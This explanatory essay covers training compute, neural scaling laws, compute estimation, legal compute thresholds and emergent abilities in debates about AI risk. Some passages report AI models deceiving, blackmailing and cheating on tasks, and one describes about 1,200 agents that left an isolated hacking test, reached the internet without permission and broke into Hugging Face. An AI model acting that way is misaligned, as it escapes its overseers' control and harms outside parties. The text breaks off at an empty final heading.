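# Public understanding of training compute and scaling laws in debates about AI risk

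## How computing power enters arguments about AI risk

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers. Such figures now appear in opinion columns and policy proposals, often in arguments about whether and how soon AI will become dangerous.

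Computing power comes up in arguments about AI risk because scale has mattered so much to AI itself. Much of AI's recent improvement came from making existing kinds of system bigger, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), although for most of the field's history many researchers expected progress to come from new insights into intelligence. The computer scientist Richard Sutton named this pattern "the bitter lesson" in 2019. *Scaling*, a chapter in a textbook from the French safety centre CeSIA, gives the example of chess, where researchers spent years writing grandmasters' knowledge into programs, but a machine that relied on brute-force search beat the world champion. If ability follows from scale, and scale can be counted and projected, then it looks possible to forecast ability. A compute-based forecast extends a trend in compute, or in some measure thought to follow from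 compute, and infers what AI will be able to do.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, with connections of different strengths between them. It takes in numbers that represent text or an image. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next, and the last layer outputs a prediction. The connection strengths make up most of the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers set during training rather than by hand. Leading models have hundreds of billions of parameters, which CeSIA compares to knobs.

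A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poorly it predicted the token that actually came next. On the usual measure, the loss for one token is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 100%, about 0.7 if it gave 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. The training algorithm calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the average loss, adjusts all the parameters accordingly, and repeats this with more text, over trillions of tokens.

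Each adjustment to a model's parameters during training takes arithmetic. A model with more parameters needs more arithmetic per token, and training on more tokens means more adjustments, so the numbers of parameters and tokens largely determine the training compute. This first stage, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Once people start using it, every answer takes further calculation, known as inference compute.

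A low loss means that the model predicts text well, which most people have no reason to care about. Developers therefore also run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. A benchmark score is closer than loss to what people ordinarily call ability, though it still measures performance on a test.

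### Growth by multiplication

Training compute grows by multiplication. In the series 1, 10, 100, 1,000, each step is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal interval of time. On an ordinary chart axis, the gaps between the numbers in this series widen, but on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the numbers are evenly spaced.

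| Value | Height on an ordinary axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 mm | 0 cm |
| 10 | 1 mm | 3.3 cm |
| 100 | 1 cm | 6.7 cm |
| 1,000 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

On the ordinary axis, the line stays near the bottom and then rises steeply, even though the quantity grows by a factor of ten at every step. The logarithmic axis shows steady multiplication as a straight line and any change of pace as a bend. However, it obscures the size of absolute increases. The step from 1 to 10 adds 9 and the step from 100 to 1,000 adds 900, but both take up 3.3 centimetres. The bottom of the chart is also not zero, because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero.

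Doubling time is another way of stating the rate. If the steps in the series are a year apart, the quantity doubles about every 3.6 months. Real trends in AI are slower. *AI scaling*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI of its own work, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Training compute for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling in a little over five months.

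If training compute is growing fivefold a year, small differences in how long the trend lasts make very large differences to the total. Five years of growth at that rate would multiply compute by 3,125, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions models with roughly 3,000 times today's compute by 2030 if the trend holds. It also cites forecasts of 125-fold growth by 2030, equivalent to three years at the same rate, within the hard limits on energy, chips and data.

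### The chain from compute to harm

A quantity of arithmetic harms nobody. To get from a compute trend to a danger, a forecaster has to assume that developers will go on finding the money, chips and electricity, and then needs four further claims:

1. Models trained with more compute have lower loss.
2. Models with lower loss do better on tests.
3. Models that do better on tests can do more real work.
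4. Models that can do enough real work will cause serious harm, or people will lose control of them.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence is of very uneven quality.

The step from compute to loss has the best support. Researchers have described it with formulas called scaling laws, and the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", which may fail at untested scales.

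Test scores change less predictably than loss. Overall performance can improve smoothly while a particular skill appears suddenly. Prompting models to work step by step sharply improved their ability to add large numbers without any additional training compute. Test questions in the training data can also inflate scores.

The same assessment describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI performs on tests and how it performs in real work. In one study it cites, an AI agent (a model set up to carry out tasks by itself) wrote code that ran, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, which used the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex tasks with AI help, though they believed it had made them faster. Findings like these go out of date quickly. *What if automating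 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures that put AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the low single digits in January 2025 and at over 80% in May 2026. Unlike benchmark scores, these figures come from real work, but they don't measure how much more gets done.

Scaling charts do not show whether AI that can do more work will cause harm. Misuse requires someone who wants to do damage, a skill they lack that AI supplies, and defences that fail. For biological weapons, it is still hard to tell how much the physical difficulties hold people back. Loss of control requires that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and that nobody can stop them. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, treats this as a separate question from how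 fast AI will progress. Amodei is among the best-known believers in scaling, but he rejects the view that training will inevitably produce machines that seek power. His concern is based on behaviour that developers have seen, such as deception, blackmail and cheating on tasks, and on how hard AI behaviour is to predict. A reader could therefore accept either his case for rapid progress or his case for danger without accepting the other.

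### One chain, opposite conclusions

Public arguments usually take far fewer steps from computing power to risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei writes that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". If they hold for another year or two, he writes, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he goes on to discuss risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems acting on their own. His first claim links compute directly to general ability, although a scaling law in the strict sense relates compute only to loss. For the cyber risk, though, Amodei has evidence that doesn't depend on scaling laws, namely what Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview revealed about the threat from frontier models.

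Rohit Krishnan draws the opposite conclusion from the same materials in *The AI vibe shift*, a Freethink essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He argues that policymakers had treated 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold of danger, and that developers have since passed it. He also says developers released models above 10²⁵ FLOP with little safety training, and there were "No worldwide Pentagon hacks". The next data centre, he adds, may need "an order of magnitude more investment for linear gains in performance".

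Amodei's exponential progress and Krishnan's linear gains may describe the same curve, though they seem contradictory. Suppose that a score rises by five points whenever compute grows tenfold. Each five-point gain then costs ten times as much as the one before, which is discouraging. But if compute grows fivefold a year, the score still climbs by about 3.5 points every year without slowing down. The result is exponential only on a measure where ability itself multiplies, such as the length of the tasks that a model can finish. The real disagreement is mostly about whether such a measure tracks anything that matters outside the laboratory, rather than whether to call progress "exponential" or "linear".

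Krishnan's point about the thresholds is weaker. Laws use compute thresholds to identify which models regulators should examine. A threshold is not a prediction that disaster will occur at that figure, so passing it without incident refutes only people who had made such a prediction. The period without incident also ended in the summer of 2026, when roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe the episode as an example of AI systems escaping human oversight.

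The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), sees it as negligence by a company in a hurry. Newport worries about AI even though he rejects the idea that more computing power alone will lead to superintelligence. "Simply scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough," he writes of large language models, but he still expects harm in the form of "cyber mayhem."

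Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, argued in Fortune (2025) that the measures which had improved with scale were not the ones that count, an objection he first published in 2022. Later results have made the broad form of this objection harder to maintain. For example, models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. But recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after pre-training and from inference compute, so it is unclear how much credit the original scaling laws deserve for them. CeSIA distinguishes two positions. The strong scaling hypothesis is that more compute and data for today's designs will be enough to reach transformative AI. The weak scaling hypothesis is that scale remains the main driver, but particular bottlenecks need improved designs and algorithms.

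A warning about AI can set out each step of its argument, as Chan and colleagues do when they consider what happens if AI takes over AI research and improves its own software with no new hardware. Compute could slow this process, because experiments use it up. They assess the evidence on each obstacle separately. On diminishing returns to research, limited historical data favour acceleration. The evidence on compute is mixed, and they report no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs of three months or more. A reader who doubts one of these judgements can see how the conclusion would change.

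### What it means to understand such an argument

"Understanding" a forecast can mean knowing the words, following the inference, or judging whether the inference is sound.

The terms are harder to learn than they look because specialists use them inconsistently. "Compute" can mean a total number of operations, a speed in operations per second, or the chips themselves. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined scaling laws as relationships between a model's size or resources and its "performance", which could mean loss, test scores or useful work. A reader using that definition could move from the first claim in the chain to the third without noticing.

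Following the inference means seeing which claims depend on which others. Someone who follows Amodei's argument can point to the "if" in it and say what would be left of the conclusion if scaling stopped. This doesn't require believing the premises or having much technical knowledge. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a forum post written as a series of numbered premises, asks anyone who disagrees to name the premise they reject. That is a fair question to ask non-specialists, but they may well find the premise the whole argument depends on and still have no way to tell whether it is true.

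Judging whether an argument is sound requires evidence for every link in it, and even a careful reader may be unable to get that evidence. AI companies hold much of it, such as how far AI already speeds up research and how well their safeguards work. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making the companies report this information, because outside experts cannot see it either.

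## What training compute measures and what it leaves out

Developers often keep a model's training compute secret, but outsiders who know a few facts about the model can estimate it by multiplication. Public charts such as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* take their figures from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models. Some of those figures are close to exact, and others could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

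### Two ways to count

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for that database, describes two main methods. One is to count the operations that the model's design requires. For a language model this comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass through the network, the program multiplies each parameter by the number arriving along its connection and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards from the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating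 training compute of deep learning models*, so the backward pass adds four operations. Adjusting the parameters adds little to the total, because developers usually do it only once for a large batch of tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

In some designs, such as "mixture of experts" models, each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula should include only the parameters in that part. Text repeated during training counts each time it is processed.

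The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI illustrates the calculation with Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 "V100-days", where one V100-day is one V100 chip working for a day. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, so at an assumed utilisation of 30%, training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 took about forty times as much. At 25% utilisation, the rate researchers have given for GPT-3, training it would have taken some 320 years on a single V100, or about 12 days on 10,000 of them.

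When Epoch AI applied both methods to the same few models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. It prefers to count operations, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, which changes the total by a factor of two. The total also covers only the final version of a model, not the trial runs before it, so it understates the compute used to develop the model.

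### Totals and speeds

FLOP measures a total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second and so performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. The two measures are easy to confuse because their abbreviations are so similar: "FLOPS" usually means the speed, while "FLOPs" often means the total.

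Specialists also confuse total operations with operations per second. An appendix to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives operations per second as the usual unit for the compute thresholds in AI law, and lists 10²⁶ as one of them. That threshold is actually a total. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the whole site can perform about 1.5 × 10²¹. Reaching 10²⁶ operations per second would take more than 65,000 such data centres, whereas Colossus 2 alone could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days at 40% utilisation.

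Lawmakers have had to work with loose wording too. A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, describes 10²⁶ FLOP as "a measure of computational power", but most people would take "power" to mean a rate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set both kinds of threshold, a total for training runs and a speed for clusters of chips.

### When the developer discloses nothing

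If a company publishes neither the model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI's researchers look for other evidence, such as a leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast or the size of a data centre. If they find none, they can estimate compute from test scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then read off the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. This gives a useful rough estimate, but plotting such estimates against test scores would be partly circular. Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of any analysis of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

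Each entry in the database has a confidence label, which stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | Margin | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | The developer states the chips and the training time |
| Likely | 10 times higher or lower | A detailed leak, or a data centre of known size |
| Speculative | 31 times higher or lower | Second-hand reports, or comparison with similar models |

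GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is in the speculative group. The usual estimate of its training compute is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the interval runs from about 6 × 10²³, only twice GPT-3's total, to about 6 × 10²⁶. The compute estimate may be more certain than this, because the label describes whichever of a model's compute, parameters and data is least certain. Our World in Data lets readers colour its chart by whether the developer reported a figure or Epoch AI estimated it, which is worth doing before drawing any conclusion from a single point.

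### How fast it has grown

Training GPT-2 (2019) took roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. Both jumps were around seventyfold, but the first took OpenAI little more than a year and the second almost three, so model generations are a poor unit of time. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. That fits the trend of fivefold growth a year, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

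When compute grows fivefold a year, a 31-fold error equals about two years of growth. An error that large can badly misplace one model, but it matters much less to a trend in which the top models' compute has risen about 10,000-fold, unless the estimates for recent models are all too high or all too low. The choice of which models to include has caused bigger problems for estimates of the trend. An influential OpenAI analysis from 2018 found a doubling time of 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data and found a doubling time closer to six months. Over five years, compute would grow about 200,000-fold at the shorter doubling time and about 1,000-fold at the longer one.

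These rates describe single training runs. The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in leading single training runs, since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips, latest year | 2.6 times | 9 months |

A journalist could therefore correctly write that AI compute doubles every five months or every nine. The compute used in single training runs has grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because runs last longer. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Runs longer than about nine months are no longer economical, and developers may reach that limit around 2027. If run times stopped growing and nothing else changed, the annual growth in compute per run would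 fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

The other reason is that the leading companies have been taking a larger share of the chips. They could do this because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Once they hold most of it, their growth will depend more directly on total production. Epoch AI argues that scaling at today's pace would then require production to speed up, when the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Anyone who extends the fivefold trend far into the 2030s is assuming that production will speed up.

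### What the total leaves out

Training compute counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the same number of operations achieves more as methods improve. Suppose researchers find a way to reach the same loss with a third of the arithmetic. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method then matches a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one, so its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If developers also use five times as much hardware, effective compute rises fifteenfold while raw compute rises fivefold.

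The trebling is invented, but real estimates exist for refinements made after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite findings that these can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. A model with 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training could then perform like one with anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The range is wide because effective compute depends on the method chosen as the baseline and on the task. A technique that helps greatly with mathematics, for example, may do little for translation. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

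Hooker (2024) explains in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that removing duplicates and poor text from the training data also lets developers reach the same performance with less training. She cites small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B.

That comparison uses parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10²⁴. The smaller model still performed better with less compute, which supports Hooker's point, but Falcon 180B used only about five times as much compute despite having more than twenty times as many parameters.

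Some training compute totals include reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, and others do not. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone. They found that later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Those figures predate the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Developers train such models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. It is also unclear whether the public totals include fine-tuning. Our World in Data describes its totals as pre-training plus fine-tuning, but Epoch AI, which supplies them, says it records fine-tuning separately.

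Training compute excludes inference compute, which is the compute used to run the model. Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 350 billion operations per token for GPT-3. A model uses a hundred times as much compute when it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering as when it answers in 100 tokens, but its training compute is the same. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a legal threshold for training compute might match models above it by using more inference compute. However, methods for using extra inference compute tend to reach a plateau, and giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it.

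### The number in law

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and classes such a model as carrying systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's text of the article still contained the original threshold as of 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the EU's July 2026 amendments postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for the largest models on schedule.

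California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Department of Technology quotes the definition, which expressly counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

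The two laws treat small but capable models differently. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute, while California's definition does not allow this. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

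Even policy experts can misjudge how current models compare with the legal threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the 10²⁶ threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs and concludes that no model meets it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 had already exceeded it fivefold two months before the governor signed the law. The Brookings article also says the law covers five to eight companies, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that no model is close to the threshold. The error matters because it makes a law that applies to existing models seem to apply only to hypothetical ones.

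### The dispute over thresholds

Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter". They call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk, because every link between compute and harm is imperfect. But developers can estimate it before training starts, and they can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Companies that rent out chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold mostly spares small firms. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a training run of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million, and of one of 10²⁶ at about $70 million. They argue that models above the threshold should then face proper tests, and that the results should decide which safeguards the law requires. EU law already filters online platforms this way, with extra duties for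 those that have at least 45 million monthly users.

Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, grow with model size but appear far below either threshold. Vague rules for counting operations also give companies loopholes. She proposes replacing the fixed number with one that changes each year based on the models released, and combining it with an index of several measures of risk.

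One part of her case has weakened. In 2024 she could point out that no deployed model met the American threshold, which therefore did nothing about present risks. Models have since passed it, and the more likely problem now is the other one she named, a threshold so low that it covers too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10²⁶. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls by about a third annually, and smaller companies become able to reach it.

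Heim and Koessler reply, with some justification, that Hooker lacks nuance about what a threshold is for. Much of her evidence shows that compute is a bad measure of danger, which they grant, and they too want regulators to update the figures and add other measures. Her moving threshold also has a practical flaw. If it depends on what everyone else releases that year, a company can't know before training whether the law will apply to it. But Heim and Koessler are too relaxed about measurement. They say the exact method of counting is not critical because compute grows about fourfold a year anyway. That is true for models far from the threshold. For a model close to it, including or leaving out a large reinforcement learning stage could decide whether the law applies, and an outsider working with a 31-fold margin could not tell.

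A legislator can understand much of this dispute without knowing why the formula contains a 6. They need to know that the compute figure is a total, that 10²⁶ is ten times 10²⁵, and that a threshold only selects models for examination. Whether a threshold is suitable then depends largely on what the law requires of developers who cross it. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible duties. A legislator who wants to impose burdensome ones has good reason to side with Hooker. So does one who worries most about the misuse of small models, because no compute threshold will catch those.

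If refinement and inference compute now supply much of a model's ability, a training total misses more every year. To learn how much, a legislator would have to rely on specialists and on data that companies hold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can apply a definition before training, whether it is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are close to the advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute, and they would count against most of the alternatives that Hooker prefers.

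## What neural scaling laws predict

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the compute, parameters or data used to train it. Researchers train many small models and fit a curve to the results, and developers use the curve to plan models that are too expensive to train more than once. Two studies, from 2020 and 2022, supply most of the laws that people cite in arguments about AI, and neither study's formula includes a term for what a model can do. The later study corrected the earlier one on how to allocate a fixed amount of compute.

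### The 2020 experiments

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most of the team, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the researchers measured each model's loss on text they had kept out of training.

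They also varied the models' shape, making some deep and narrow and others shallow and wide. As long as the number of parameters stayed the same, this changed the loss by only a few percent. Scale mattered far more, and in an orderly way. Loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always divides the loss by the same amount:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, and C is the training compute, assuming the developer picks the best model size for that amount of compute. C₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but it has no deeper meaning because its value depends on how the text is split into tokens. The exponent, 0.050, determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. Similar formulas relate loss to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and to the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095.

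With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11%, because it divides the loss by 10^0.050, or about 1.12. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 2.38. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes between eight and nine years.

The study also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

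### The 2022 correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). In one experiment, they fixed a compute budget and varied the model size. A small model could train on a lot of text but had too few parameters to make full use of it, while a very large one used up the budget before it had seen enough text. The loss was lowest at a size in between. They repeated this for nine budgets and found that the best model size and the best amount of text grow at about the same rate, so each should roughly triple with ten times the compute. Two other methods gave similar answers.

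They also fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The term with N is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss due to limited training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure what comes after "she ordered a cup of".

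The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots on a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The formula also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the original study's other two methods gave about 20. One of that study's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37, which also imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

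Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size. The losses in this table come from the corrected formula, and the scores are on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
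| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss due to limited training | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher had parameters to spare and too little text. Chinchilla beat it in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 study's error about the balance between model size and training data to its training schedule, which was the same for every model however much text it saw. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives a different explanation. The 2020 study did not count embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into numbers. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but can be half of a small one, and the study's models were small. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and counted their parameters both ways. With embeddings included,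 the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49, close to the 2022 result. Without them, the exponent was 0.74, close to the 2020 result. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also reproduced the older result by copying its settings and its way of counting. The 2020 study's way of counting had led developers to allocate compute poorly when training models a hundred times larger than any in the study.

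Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama-3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900. This is consistent with the 2022 result, which identified the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run.

### Why "law" is a misleading word

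Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, but Kaplan and colleagues had no such derivation in their 2020 study, and they acknowledged in its appendix that they lacked a "solid theoretical understanding" of any of the formulas. Without a theory, the main way to find out where a fitted curve stops being accurate is to train a bigger model.

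Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their 2020 scaling laws must break down at or before roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though they thought this point could be ten times higher or lower. Their recipe added text so slowly that, beyond that point, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The largest known training run has since used nearly 600 times as much compute as that estimate. Developers continued scaling, but with far more text than the 2020 recipe called for.

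Researchers are still revising scaling laws. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one on several sets of training runs. On one set, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large for models far outside the fitted range as for models within it. The new formula halved the error within the range but barely reduced it far outside, the region that forecasts about future AI depend on.

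Even a formula that extrapolated perfectly would predict only loss, which is an average over all tokens, most of them routine. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and that a new model gives it a probability of 90% where the old one gave 1%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only 0.0045, which would be hard to see on a chart. A loss figure therefore can't show whether a model has become slightly better at everything or much better at something rare. The formulas don't refer to specific skills such as arithmetic, persuasion or virology, so a forecaster needs other evidence to predict when a model will acquire one or what people will do with it.

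### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities appear not to improve as smoothly as loss does, so forecasters may not be able to predict them by simply extending a curve. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to computer science, quotes Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tests of such an ability, models score no better than guessing up to a certain scale and then do much better.

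Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score a test can create the jump. Take a problem with ten steps that earns a point only if every step is right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that many emergent abilities result from the choice of measure. Suppose a task has several steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the model's accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80%, its score on the whole task stays low at first and then rises sharply. With partial credit, the same model would show steady progress.

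*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews later work on emergent abilities. Du and colleagues define emergence by loss instead of model size, calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Lu and colleagues doubt that the abilities are new, and attribute them to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. The review adds that a measure should also reflect whether a model has mastered the task, so a smooth curve doesn't settle whether an ability is emergent.

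That last point matters most for risk. Partial credit makes the curve smoother, but a computer attack that gets nine steps out of ten right still fails, so the jump in what a user can accomplish is real even if the underlying skill grew gradually. The mirage argument does suggest a chance of warning, because someone who had tracked the success rate per step could have seen the jump coming. But they would have needed to pick the right measure in advance, which is hard for a skill no model yet has. Du's definition has a similar limitation, because researchers find the loss at which an ability appears by watching models pass it.

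It's also unclear how often ability improves predictably as loss falls. One paper found predictable scaling on 39% of tasks, but *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* objects that the researchers judged informally which curves counted as predictable. If other reasonable people would sort the same plots differently, the 39% figure means little.

### The Scaling Paradox

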